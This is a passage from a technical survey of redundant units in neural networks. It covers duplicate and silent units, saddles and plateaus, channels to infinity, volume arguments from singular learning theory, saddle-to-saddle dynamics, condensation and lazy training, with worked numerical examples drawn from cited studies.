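In that example, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and two equal copies, moving the copies' incoming weights from 1 to 1.1 and 0.9 raises the loss to only about 0.00004. The rise grows with the fourth power of the separation, so doubling the separation makes the rise about sixteen times as large. The curvature given by the Hessian is zero in this direction, even though the loss rises.

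Raising the incoming weight of a silent tanh unit from 0 to 0.1, with its outgoing weight at 1, increases the loss to about 0.07, whereas small changes to an inactive ReLU unit do not affect the loss.

Fukumizu and colleagues tested this difference by fitting five-unit networks to ten noisy examples, adding inactive units, and then randomly perturbing all the weights. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 1% of the original weights' overall size. Error on new data rose with the number of surplus units for tanh but not for ReLU. Because the researchers made the surplus units inactive themselves, the experiment shows how well that state withstands perturbation but not whether training would produce it.

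The gradient is zero along an exactly flat direction, so gradient flow stops at the first perfect solution it reaches. The training loss does not then move the network towards a solution where the surplus units are silent or identical.

### Why training slows down near duplicates

A saddle can delay training for a long time. In the one-output case with equal shares, a small separation δ between the copies changes under gradient flow at the rate −½Bδ. If B is negative, the separation grows exponentially, but slowly at first when the copies are nearly identical. With B = −0.18 and a step size of 0.01, growth from 0.001 to 0.1 takes about 5,000 steps, and growth from one millionth to 0.1 takes about 12,600.

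B is proportional to the errors, so halving all the errors would double the escape time. A smaller network's solution that fits almost perfectly can therefore keep a wide network near it for much of a training run, even though it is a saddle.

Fukumizu and Amari describe a different cause of plateaus, which occurs on flat lines that contain both minima and saddles. The minima attract nearby weights. If training uses one example at a time, its noise then moves the weights randomly along the line until they reach the part made up of saddles, where the loss can fall again. This can take a long time.

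Such regions can delay training even if the best solution lies far away and has no redundant units. In *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) call the set where units coincide or vanish a pseudo-attractor, because it draws in many training paths that need not end there. They recommend the natural gradient, which rescales each step according to how much changing the weights alters the network's output. Moving near-duplicate units far apart has little effect on the output, so the method takes larger steps in those directions and largely avoids the plateau.

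### Near-duplicates that compute something new

Martinelli and colleagues also found that training often ends with two units that look like duplicates but are both needed. Their incoming weights converge, while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. The loss keeps falling very slowly along what the researchers call a channel to infinity.

Two tanh units with incoming weights 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights 51 and −49 have a combined output of 1.943 at x = 1. Merging them into one unit with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2 would change the output to 1.523. The outputs differ because the large outgoing weights of opposite sign magnify the small difference between the two units' activities, and that difference is proportional to the slope of the activation function.

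In general, let the incoming weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1. Let the outgoing weights sum to c and differ by v/ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the output of the pair approaches

cσ(w·x) + v(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The second term is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a factor that also depends on the input. For the smooth activation function softplus, that factor is the sigmoid used in standard gated linear units. In general, no single unit of the original kind can compute this sum.

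The channels run parallel to the lines of duplicates but can be some distance from them. In one experiment, the researchers took a trained three-unit network, split one unit with γ = 1.5, and nudged the weights off the line. A nudge in one direction led into a channel, and the opposite nudge led to an ordinary minimum with finite weights.

Training from ordinary random starts also led to channels. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with biases, varying the number of inputs, width, depth and target function. They counted a network as being in a channel only if it had very large weights, at least one pair of nearly parallel incoming weight vectors, and at least 90% of its late updates along the channel. Channels appeared for every target function, and more often for rougher ones. Some involved three or more units. The channels had losses similar to those of ordinary minima, and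 exact duplicates were rare or absent.

In a standard training run, such a channel would look like a flat minimum. The slope along the channel shrinks with the cube of the separation ε between the units, while the curvature across it grows as 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable once the largest curvature exceeds 2/η, so progress stops at a separation proportional to √η. A step size 100 times smaller would bring the units only ten times closer. Weight decay also stops the outgoing weights from growing.

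Similar incoming weights are therefore weak evidence of redundancy. Two neurons that share them can usually be merged with little effect if their outgoing weights are 1 and 1, but not if they are 51 and −49. Martinelli and colleagues also expect channels to exist in large language and image models, but have not yet measured how common they are there.

### Escape dimensions and the count of saddles

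Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, use the change from minimum to saddle to explain why wide networks are easier to train. Each added unit can provide new directions, which they call escape dimensions, along which the loss falls from a point that would trap a narrower network. They propose this explanation instead of the idea that width helps by making a lucky subnetwork more likely.

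The researchers illustrate this with a four-unit teacher. A three-unit student got stuck at a loss of about 10⁻⁴. They then went back to the same starting weights, split the third unit into two copies with slightly unequal outgoing weights, and trained again. The four-unit student followed almost the same path and slowed near the same loss. There the copies separated, and all four units converged to the teacher's.

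This explains how a wide network can leave a solution inherited from a narrower one. It does not rule out minima that exist only in the wide network, and it applies less well to ReLU units, where a network with duplicated units may stay at a minimum and dead units add no escape directions.

Şimşek and colleagues approach the same question by counting. Each critical point of a width-r network gives several separate flat sets in a network of width m, one for every way of making the m units copies of the r originals with no original left out. The number is

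G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)ʳ⁻ⁱ C(r, i) iᵐ, with i running from 1 to r,

where C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the r originals. For r = 2 and m = 4 it is 14: there are 16 ways to assign four units to two originals, and two of them leave one original out.

Perfect solutions can be arranged in more ways than critical points embedded from narrower networks, because surplus units whose outgoing weights sum to zero also keep the loss at its minimum. If a perfect fit needs three units, a four-unit network has 60 flat sets of perfect solutions, 36 with a duplicate unit and 24 with a silent one. If networks of widths 1 and 2 have one critical point each, embedding those points gives only 15 sets in total.

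The balance changes when the task needs more units. If a perfect fit needs 30 units and the network has 31, each critical point of a 29-unit network produces about 6.6 times as many flat sets as there are sets of perfect solutions. Widening the network further reverses this. At 300 units, a bound from Şimşek and colleagues puts the ratio of all inherited critical sets to perfect ones below 0.00004. The bound assumes that narrower networks have few distinct critical points, and only one at the width just below the minimum. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) place the crossover at about 1.5 times the minimal width. In deep networks whose hidden layers all have the same minimal and actual width, the ratio for each level of saddle is raised to the power of the number of hidden layers, so depth magnifies the imbalance in either direction.

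These counts are a poor guide to how often training succeeds. The sets differ in dimension, all have zero volume, and the count ignores how many starting points lead to each. In the earlier experiment with a four-unit teacher, a five-unit student has 360 flat sets of perfect solutions. One critical point at each smaller width would add only 181 other sets, yet many runs failed.

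## Whether flat directions favour smaller solutions

Idle weights can vary freely, so more weight settings produce a function that leaves units idle than one that needs every unit. Drawing weights at random until they fit the training data would therefore tend to produce compact solutions. According to the volume argument, training is similarly biased towards them.

Weight settings with exactly redundant neurons have zero volume in weight space, so researchers usually measure the volume of the surrounding region where the loss is within a small tolerance ε of its minimum, and how fast this volume shrinks as ε decreases.

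### The volume around a silent unit

One example is a student with one tanh unit, a·tanh(bx), learning from a teacher whose output is always zero. For small weights, tanh(bx) is close to bx, so the squared error is roughly proportional to a²b². The error is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the perfect solutions form two lines that cross at the origin.

Suppose the loss is exactly a²b² and both weights range from −1 to 1. The loss is at most ε = 0.0001 when ab lies between −0.01 and 0.01. This region has an area of 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), or about 0.22, which is 5.6% of the square. For a loss with an ordinary minimum, such as a² + b², the corresponding region is a disc of radius 0.01, with an area of about 0.0003, or 0.008% of the square. A uniform random draw from the square would land in the first region about 700 times as often as in the second.

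For small ε, the first area scales as √ε·log(1/ε) and the second as ε. Ignoring constant factors, the two areas at ε = 0.0001 are 0.092 and 0.0001.

The low-loss region is widest where the lines cross. About 18% of it lies where both weights are smaller than 0.1 in size, although this central square covers only 1% of the weight space.

### The learning coefficient and the free energy

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the general form of these laws. For a network with a smooth (strictly, analytic) loss, the low-loss volume is approximately

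V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is the multiplicity, which is unrelated to the number of units. The silent unit above has λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin. Elsewhere on the two lines, λ is also ½ but m is 1, so there is no logarithm. The ordinary minimum has λ = 1 and m = 1.

A smaller λ means that more weight settings have a low loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when the tolerance halves. In simple cases, λ is the sum of a contribution from each direction in weight space. A direction contributes ½ if the loss rises quadratically along it, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss is exactly flat. At an ordinary minimum of a network with d weights, the loss rises quadratically in every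 direction, so λ = d/2.

The theory applies most directly to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of choosing one. This probability, the posterior, combines a prior preference among weights with the fit to n training examples. The total posterior probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is its free energy:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n.

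L is the lowest average loss in the region, measured as a negative log-likelihood. A setting whose average loss exceeds L by ε has e^(−nε) times the probability of the best one, so settings with ε below about 1/n contribute most of the region's probability. Their volume is V(1/n), and its negative logarithm gives the last two terms.

With 10,000 examples, these terms add up to about 2.4 for the silent unit and 9.2 for an ordinary minimum in two dimensions. If both fit equally well, the region around the silent unit has about 920 times the probability. But the ordinary minimum becomes more probable if its average loss is lower by more than 0.0007. Bayesian learning thus favours compact solutions only when they fit almost as well as larger ones.

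Older model-selection criteria add a penalty of ½ log n for every weight, whether or not the network needs it. In the corrected formula, an extra weight can add less than this or even reduce the penalty. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) finds that the learning coefficient λ can fall with depth in polynomial networks that repeat the same two weights in every layer. The loss of deep ReLU networks is not smooth enough for the standard theory, but *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2023) proves that their free energy stays bounded when they have more layers than the task needs. Surplus layers therefore do not increase the expected error of Bayesian prediction.

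### Duplicates and silent units have different volumes

In the earlier example of two tanh units that compute 2·tanh(x), λ depends on the kind of redundancy. If one unit is silent, the loss rises quadratically in three of the four directions and is flat in the fourth. If the units are duplicates, the loss rises quadratically in two directions, rises with the fourth power in a third, as the copies separate, and is exactly flat in the last.

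| Solution | λ | Volume at ε = 0.0001, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that share the outgoing weight | 1.25 | 0.00001 |
| One silent unit | 1.5 | 0.000001 |
| A different teacher that needs both units | 2 | 0.00000001 |

If the constants were equal, a random search at this tolerance would therefore find the one-unit function about a thousand times as often as any particular two-unit function. Most of the networks it found would have duplicate units rather than silent ones. With ReLU, silent units can be more common than duplicates, because a unit that is off on every input adds nothing to λ, whereas a tanh duplicate adds ¼.

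Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, used the same flat and fourth-power directions to calculate whether a spare unit makes a perfect solution easier to hit at random. They considered networks with one input and one output, whose n units start with weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Adding a unit multiplies the chance of starting within ε of a perfect solution by at least

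0.156·A·(n + 1)²·((n + 1)/n)ⁿ·(ε/C)^(1/4).

A is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights in the solution, and C bounds how steeply the loss rises in the fourth-power direction. With ten units, A = C = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the chance grows at least 4.9-fold. Part of this gain comes from the wider network's narrower starting range. If both networks used the range for ten units, the factor would be 1.7.

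The guarantee weakens as the tolerance shrinks. At ε = 10⁻¹² the same formula gives 0.049, so it no longer shows that the spare unit helps. The derivation also assumes that the narrower network has no flat directions, so the formula only compares a network of exactly the required width with one that has a single spare unit. It does not cover adding more units for the same task.

Sareen and colleagues extend the idea to noisy data. Fitting the noise takes many more units than representing the simple function underneath, so the simple function leaves more units spare and should occupy more volume. Bayesian learning can therefore favour the simple function even though it fits the data slightly worse, whereas gradient descent that continues to zero training loss has to fit the noise as well.

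### What Bayesian sampling finds

Liam Carroll's 2021 master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, tested the preference for idle units in a ReLU network with two hidden units and two inputs. The target function also came from two units. Carroll rotated their incoming weights towards each other until one unit could compute the target alone. At each angle, he drew weight settings from the posterior in four runs of 20,000 samples.

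When one unit was enough to fit the target, most samples had one active unit and one idle unit. Very few had two active units, although such settings fitted the target just as well. The samples switched to one active unit before the target's two units fully coincided, when one unit still fitted slightly worse than two. The prior favoured small weights, which may have contributed to the preference for one active unit. That preference persisted under a flatter prior, but the sampling became unstable.

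A second test used the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is non-zero at a time, to two numbers and then reconstructs them. The network has a two-dimensional weight vector and a bias for each input, or 18 parameters in all. In its best solutions, the weight vectors form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon represents only five and leaves the three parameters for the sixth free to vary within limits.

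Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated λ for both shapes. Rotating the hexagon as a whole does not change the loss, which leaves 17 directions and gives λ = 8.5. The pentagon's three idle weights reduce this to 7. Its loss is higher, at 0.06874 against 0.04819, so the free energies are equal when

0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + a constant.

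Chen and colleagues predicted that the switch from pentagon to hexagon would come at about 600 examples. Leaving the constant out of the formula would have given about 445. Sampling from the posterior showed the switch between 600 and 700, so the formula worked well at a moderate number of examples, even though its derivation assumes a very large number. For small data sets, the network with idle weights was more probable despite fitting the data worse.

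### Flatness from lost information

Flatness can also be explained by the training examples instead of the units. Suppose a network has N weights and fits k examples exactly. Each example has a gradient, which measures how the network's output on that example changes with each weight. Under squared error, a direction is flat to second order if it is perpendicular to all k gradients. If the gradients are linearly independent, there are N − k flat directions, which is Cooper's count. A solution has more only if some gradients are linear combinations of others.

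A network can have extra flat directions without redundant units if it discards information that distinguishes its inputs. If an early layer has the same activities for two inputs, the gradients for all later weights are identical. If every ReLU unit in that layer is off for the same 50 examples, the earlier weights also have no effect on those outputs, so all 50 gradients coincide. The network then has 49 more flat directions than it would if the gradients were independent. Its units need not be redundant, because they may all be active on other examples.

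Duplicate units can also produce extra flat directions. Suppose a network with 20 weights fits 100 examples and is widened to N weights by splitting units. The gradients of the wide network's outputs on those examples still span at most 20 dimensions, so it has at least N − 20 flat directions, 80 more than the minimum of N − 100. But if the narrow network has 100 or more weights, its gradients for the 100 examples may already be independent. The widened network can then have exactly N − 100 flat directions, the same number as a solution that needs every unit.

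On a fixed training set, a compact solution is therefore sure to have extra flat directions only if it has fewer weights than there are examples. Singular learning theory's more general conclusion comes from the limit in which the network stays fixed while the number of examples grows, and many over-parametrised networks are far from that limit.

Early tests of the information account, on networks with about 20 weights and four examples, gave little support to the idea that training favours solutions with more flat directions. The number of flat directions poorly predicted which solution training found. Networks with more surplus weights were less likely to reach a solution with extra flat directions, perhaps because they also had more solutions without them.

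### Gradient descent is not a sampler

The chance that gradient descent reaches a solution depends on how many starting points lead to it, which is a different quantity from the volume of low-loss settings around it. With the loss a²b², for example, gradient flow changes a at the rate −2ab² and b at the rate −2a²b, so a² − b² stays constant. From a = 1 and b = 0.5, the weights converge to a ≈ 0.87 and b = 0. The gradient is zero along the line b = 0, so they do not continue to the origin, where the low-loss region is widest. They reach the origin only if both weights start with the same absolute value.

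The toy model of superposition shows a similar difference. Chen and colleagues trained it by SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the hexagon to dominate the posterior. The loss often stalled at values that matched known polygons, but they never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that the two shapes may be too far apart, that a barrier of high loss may separate them, or that the move is possible but rare.

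Random search can also do worse than gradient descent. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which a product of weight matrices has to match data about an unknown matrix. They drew weights at random until the product fitted the data, and proved that its predictions became worse as width increased and that gradient descent did better in wide factorisations. Increasing the depth improved the random search.

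Extra width can weaken the preference for simple solutions, even though it adds weights that could be idle. For example, when two matrices of independent random weights are multiplied, each entry of the product is a sum with one term per hidden unit. With many units, the entries behave almost like independent random numbers, so matching the known entries reveals little about the others. This weakening does not contradict the volume law, which describes what happens in a fixed network as the tolerance approaches zero.

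### Adding noise to gradient descent

The best reply to the objection is that training is noisy. Langevin dynamics, which adds equal random noise in every direction to gradient descent, samples from a Bayesian posterior if it runs for long enough. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses how the weights move along a set of perfect solutions with this noise.

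In the a²b² example, suppose the weights are on the line b = 0. Noise keeps pushing b slightly away from zero, where the loss falls if a moves towards zero. The smaller a is, the more b can fluctuate. Averaged over these fluctuations, the force on a is −1/a, which grows stronger near the origin. In Larsson's heuristic calculation, the weights reach the origin and stay there in the limit of small steps. So a unit that was silent because one of its weights was zero ends up with both at zero.

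Larsson derives a similar drift for general smooth losses, towards regions with a smaller λ, or with the same λ and a higher multiplicity. He does not prove that the whole process converges to the motion he describes. His analysis excludes ReLU and assumes noise of equal strength in all directions, whereas SGD's noise comes from differences between training examples. If the network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD without weight decay stops even on a flat line.

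Researchers still treat the link to ordinary training as unproven. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its connection to SGD as only a conjecture. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open problem whether the theory predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

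### Measuring λ during training

Lau and colleagues developed a way to estimate λ in large networks. Starting from the trained weights, they run noisy gradient descent with a penalty that keeps the weights nearby, and record how much the loss rises on average. They then multiply this rise by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, to estimate λ. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 109.

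They applied the method to ResNet18 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy, even though most runs reached almost zero training loss. Training settings can therefore influence which of several well-fitting solutions a network reaches, and the lower estimates are consistent with the idea that noise favours flatter regions. It is unclear from these estimates whether idle units caused the flatness, because lost information and other symmetries also lower λ.

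The estimates are uncertain. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues point out that the sampling method is not guaranteed to converge. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, compared estimates with known values. In linear networks with a narrow middle layer of r units and 100 inputs and outputs, λ should be 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve had the right shape, but its two coefficients were about 13% and 14% too small.

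For polynomials, the estimates also fell below the expected value of half the number of coefficients. Two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval, so Lakkapragada's suggestion that they might coincide on the restricted range of inputs does not explain this. A more likely cause is that high powers barely affect the output on that range (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth). An estimate made with noise of finite size would treat such nearly flat directions as flat, and it could make the same error in a neural network whose units all have some small effect.

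Lakkapragada also tested whether changes in free energy predict how long training takes to move between solutions. He trained 500 networks to add numbers modulo 53. Of these, 168 showed grokking, meaning that they first memorised the training examples and only later learned to predict the rest. Free energy was related to the delay in the predicted direction, but weakly. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the relation depended on how he identified the transitions, so he judged that test inconclusive.

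The clearest pattern during training is a move from simple solutions to complex ones. In the toy model, Chen and colleagues found that SGD left flatter solutions for increasingly complex ones that fit better, and that each sudden drop in the loss came with a rise in the estimated λ. The estimator gave impossible negative values at some of the flattest points, but it still ranked the solutions in the expected order. Chen and colleagues propose that each drop corresponds to a switch in the Bayesian posterior as the number of examples grows. Their analysis supported this for most of the drops they observed and was inconclusive for two.

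## Training from small weights adds units one at a time

A wide network may also end at a compact solution because training never switched its spare units on. When all weights start close to zero, the network often behaves at first as if it had one unit, then two, and so on until it fits the data. The sudden drops in loss in the toy model of superposition are consistent with this pattern. Differences in how fast weights grow are enough to explain it, without invoking volume or noise.

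### Relations between units that gradient flow preserves

Identical units stay identical under gradient flow. In their 2026 study of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, Zhang and colleagues prove that gradient flow also preserves three other relations:

- A unit with zero incoming and outgoing weights stays at zero, if its activity is then zero on every input.
- If all the weights of one ReLU unit are the same positive multiple of another's, they remain so.
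- In a layer without an activation function, a unit whose weights are a linear combination of other units' weights remains that combination.

Suppose ReLU unit 2 has incoming and outgoing weights three times those of ReLU unit 1. Its activity is three times as large, and so is the gradient for its outgoing weight. The gradient for its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight, so it is also three times as large, and the ratio between the two units' weights never changes.

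The weight settings that satisfy such a relation form an invariant manifold, a surface in weight space that gradient flow cannot leave. Each additional relation lowers the effective width by one. A network of 100 units that satisfies 98 such relations can compute only what a two-unit network can, however long it trains. If it converges, it converges to an embedded critical point of the two-unit network, which is often a saddle of the full network.

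In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the weights move from one saddle to the next. Near a saddle of effective width h, the loss hardly changes for a while. The weights then leave along a manifold of effective width h + 1, the loss drops quickly, and the weights slow down again near a saddle of that width.

Random starting weights satisfy none of these relations, so something has to bring the weights close to a manifold and keep them there. Zhang and colleagues identify two possible causes, one in the data and the other in the starting weights.

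Their list of invariant manifolds may be incomplete. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2025) proves that, for generic two-layer networks, every invariant manifold that exists regardless of the training data comes from symmetries of the architecture. Particular data sets could still add others.

### Different growth rates in the data

Consider a network with ten inputs, 100 hidden units without an activation function, and two outputs. The inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The first output should equal 2x₁ and the second x₂.

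While the weights are tiny, the output is almost zero and the gradients depend only on the targets. In every unit, the weight from input 1 and the weight to output 1 make each other grow at the rate s₁ = 2. The weights from input 2 and to output 2 grow in the same way at the rate s₂ = 1. Each of these routes from input to output is called a mode. For other data, the singular value decomposition of the input-target correlation matrix gives the modes and their rates.

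Suppose the weights in each mode start with a combined size of 0.001. After time t, the first mode has grown to 0.001·e^(2t) and the second to 0.001·e^t. The first reaches size one when t = ½ ln 1000, or about 3.45, and the second is then 0.001 × e^3.45, or about 0.032. In general, if both modes start at size ε, the second has size ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches one.

| Initial size | Growth rates | Second mode when the first reaches one |
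|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 and 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 2 and 1 | 0.032 |
| 0.000001 | 2 and 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 2 and 1.9 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 2 and 2 | 1 |

At this point all 100 units have grown, but almost entirely along the first mode. Their weights are nearly proportional, so the network is close to a manifold of effective width one. The first mode stops growing once the first output is correct. The loss (half the mean squared error), which began at 2.5, then stays near 0.5 for a while. The second mode reaches half its final strength at about t = 6.9, after which the loss falls towards zero.

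The trained network has an effective width of two, although all 100 of its units are active. The units are redundant because they are linearly dependent, which gives the weight matrices low rank.

If the two growth rates are equal, the network learns both modes together, without first passing through an effective width of one. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, only the initial plateau remained when the singular values were equal. Adding units to a linear network made little difference, because the data determine the growth rates.

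### Different starting weights

The second mechanism does leave units almost inactive. It occurs when a unit's activity depends on a product of two of its own weights, as in a network that squares its summed inputs, or in a linear attention head, where the query and key weights multiply each other. A unit's weights then grow faster as they get larger.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches size one at t = 999, when the second has grown only to 1/(1,250 − 999), or about 0.004. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have stayed at 80% of the first.

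One unit therefore accounts for nearly all of the network's output until the loss reaches a plateau, while the others stay close to their starting size. Then one of the remaining units outgrows the others in the same way. If two units are enough for the task, the rest stay near zero, and deleting them would have almost no effect.

Width matters more here than in the linear case. With more units, the largest starting values tend to be closer together. A second unit that started at 0.00099 would already have reached 0.09 when the first unit reached 1. As expected, adding heads to a linear attention layer shortened the plateaus in the simulations. Making the singular values equal also shortened the plateaus but did not remove them, since the heads still started from different weights.

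Tanh networks fit neither description well. Small tanh units are almost linear, so at first they grow along a single mode. But two tanh units with proportional weights are not duplicates once the weights are large, and gradient flow does not keep the weights proportional. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle. In their simulations, a network with the activation x·tanh(x), which is roughly quadratic near zero, did move from saddle to saddle.

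Their analysis of growth rates covers only two-layer networks, although they observed similar stages in deeper ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) adds evidence from networks with three layers of weights and ten units per hidden layer. Near a saddle, the weights the network was not yet using stayed small while their directions converged, much as they had at the start of training. The paper's theorem does not cover ReLU, but ReLU networks behaved the same way.

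### Condensation

When ReLU networks start training from small weights, groups of units come to point in the same direction. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, call this condensation. In one experiment, a network of 100 ReLU units learned a function built from four ReLU units, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Its active units gathered in a few directions early on, and the number of directions grew as the fit improved. Some units were off on every training input, and their weights never changed.

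One ReLU unit can replace a whole group of units that share a direction, but for tanh units this holds only approximately. When 1,000 tanh units learned the function tanh(x), they ended up in two opposite directions, and smaller starting weights made the grouping tighter. tanh(x) and tanh(2x) have the same direction but are different functions, so counting directions can understate the effective width of a tanh network.

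The activation function limits the number of early directions through its multiplicity, which is the order of its first derivative that is not zero at the origin. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) gives tanh a multiplicity of 1 and x·tanh(x) a multiplicity of 2. In experiments, the number of early directions was at most twice the multiplicity, with one opposite pair for tanh and two pairs for x·tanh(x).

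Condensation also occurs in image classifiers. A network with a single convolutional layer of 32 filters was trained from extremely small weights until it classified every training image of handwritten digits correctly. Its filters ended up pointing in two opposite directions, and it classified 97.6% of test images correctly. In a standard ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet photographs, the filters in the last convolutional layer formed groups, but those in the first layer did so much less. Xu and colleagues describe condensation as a tendency rather than a state that every network reaches, and warn that merging the units of a loose group can harm performance.

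### Why ReLU units turn before they grow

While all the weights are tiny, the error on each example is minus its target. Gradient descent then moves a unit's incoming weights along the average of target times input over the examples that activate the unit, multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. This can change the direction of a small unit's incoming weights as fast as a large unit's, but a unit of size λ takes time proportional to log(1/λ) to grow large enough to affect the output. If λ is small enough, the units finish turning before they noticeably affect the output.

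Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They prove that if the initial weights are small enough, nearly every unit ends the early phase either pointing in one of a few directions set by the data or off on all examples. The required weight scale λ depends on the data but not on the width, so the result holds even for infinitely many units. The proof needs some technical conditions, and a small fraction of units may turn arbitrarily slowly.

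Units that align at the start of training may later separate. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) follows them to the end of training in a simple case, where a single ReLU unit, the teacher, provides the targets and every training input lies within 45 degrees of its weight vector. Units with positive outgoing weights form one bundle, which grows and moves towards the teacher without splitting. Those with negative outgoing weights turn away from the data and switch off. The loss goes to zero, and as the starting weights shrink towards zero, the final network approaches one in which every non-zero unit is a multiple of the teacher. For this family of tasks, training from very small weights therefore ends close to the compact solution.

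The theorem requires extremely small starting weights. With ten examples and 200 units, its bound on the starting scale λ is below 10⁻¹¹⁰⁰ even in the most favourable case, far too small for a computer's ordinary number format to store. The experiments used much larger scales, between about 10⁻⁸ and 16, to train networks of 200 units with ordinary gradient descent. The largest angle between active units at the end of training shrank steadily as the scale fell.

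Chistikov and colleagues also found that, for some data sets, a perfect solution with units in two directions can have a smaller sum of squared weights than any perfect solution with units in only one. Preferring solutions with few directions is therefore different from preferring solutions with small weights.

### When the network stops too early

Alignment can also leave a wide network unable to fit data that two units could fit. Boursier and Flammarion prove this for a family of three-example data sets, one of which has inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1. Each ReLU unit has a weight and a bias.

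The average of target times input is zero for the weight and 0.7 for the bias. All units with positive outgoing weights that are active on at least one example therefore turn towards zero weight and positive bias. They then add only a constant to the output, which settles at 0.7, the average target, as they grow. This is too low for the targets at both ends and too high for those in the middle.

Two ReLU units, one rising to the left and one to the right, would fit all three points. A new unit with a positive outgoing weight would lower the loss if it were active at only one end, but no such unit remains. A unit with a negative outgoing weight would lower the loss only if it were more active in the middle than on average at the two ends, which is impossible because ReLU is convex. The network therefore stays equivalent to a single unit, regardless of its width or how long it trains.

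The proof assumes that each unit's outgoing weight starts at least as large as its incoming weights, which keeps the outgoing weight from ever changing sign. Without this condition, some outgoing weights change sign early on, units remain in useful directions, and the network fits these three points. But in another experiment without the condition, training produced a network equivalent to one with five units, on data that required eight. Earlier work by Chizat and Bach shows that an infinitely wide network with smooth activation functions can keep units in all directions, which rules out this kind of failure.

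Stopping early can improve predictions when the targets are noisy. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024), by the same two researchers, studies data from a linear rule plus random noise. It proves that with d inputs and more than about d³ log d examples, a network of any width ends close to the best linear fit and never fits the noise. The proof again needs special assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

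Their experiments relaxed those assumptions. Networks of 10,000 units with five inputs stopped fitting the training set perfectly once it reached around 3,000 examples. With 500 examples, 69% of the units pointed away from the linear solution (a cosine similarity below 0.9), and the network fitted the noise. With 5,000 examples, 91% of the units were aligned with it, and the error on new data was close to the noise level. A few stray units still grew late in training to fit individual points, but they had little effect on the predictions.

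So a wide network needs enough data to become narrow in this way. When there are no more examples than input dimensions, the number of stable directions can grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ for n examples with perpendicular inputs, and many groups of units may survive the early phase. Whether they last until the end of training is an open question, except in extremely wide networks, where earlier work proved that the final effective width is two.

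### Large starting weights and lazy training

With large starting weights, no unit needs to change much. Suppose 1,000 units each contribute the product of one incoming and one outgoing weight, and all these weights have size 1, with signs that make the contributions cancel. Raising the output from 0 to 1 then takes a change of about 0.0005 in each weight. If the weights instead start at 0.001, with all contributions positive, they have to grow to about 0.032 to produce an output of 1, which is more than thirty times their starting size.

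In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when the network's output stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights, so the units' features hardly change. The loss can fall quickly to zero while all units move slightly and none drop out. They trained two-layer ReLU networks, the students, to match a teacher network with three units. When the starting weights were small, the student's units moved towards the teacher's three directions. When they were large, training was lazy, and the student fitted the training data almost as well without finding those directions but made worse predictions on new data.

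*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that a lazy network can still learn features through statistical patterns spread over many units. But each unit's weights stay close to their initial values, so training creates no silent or duplicate units.

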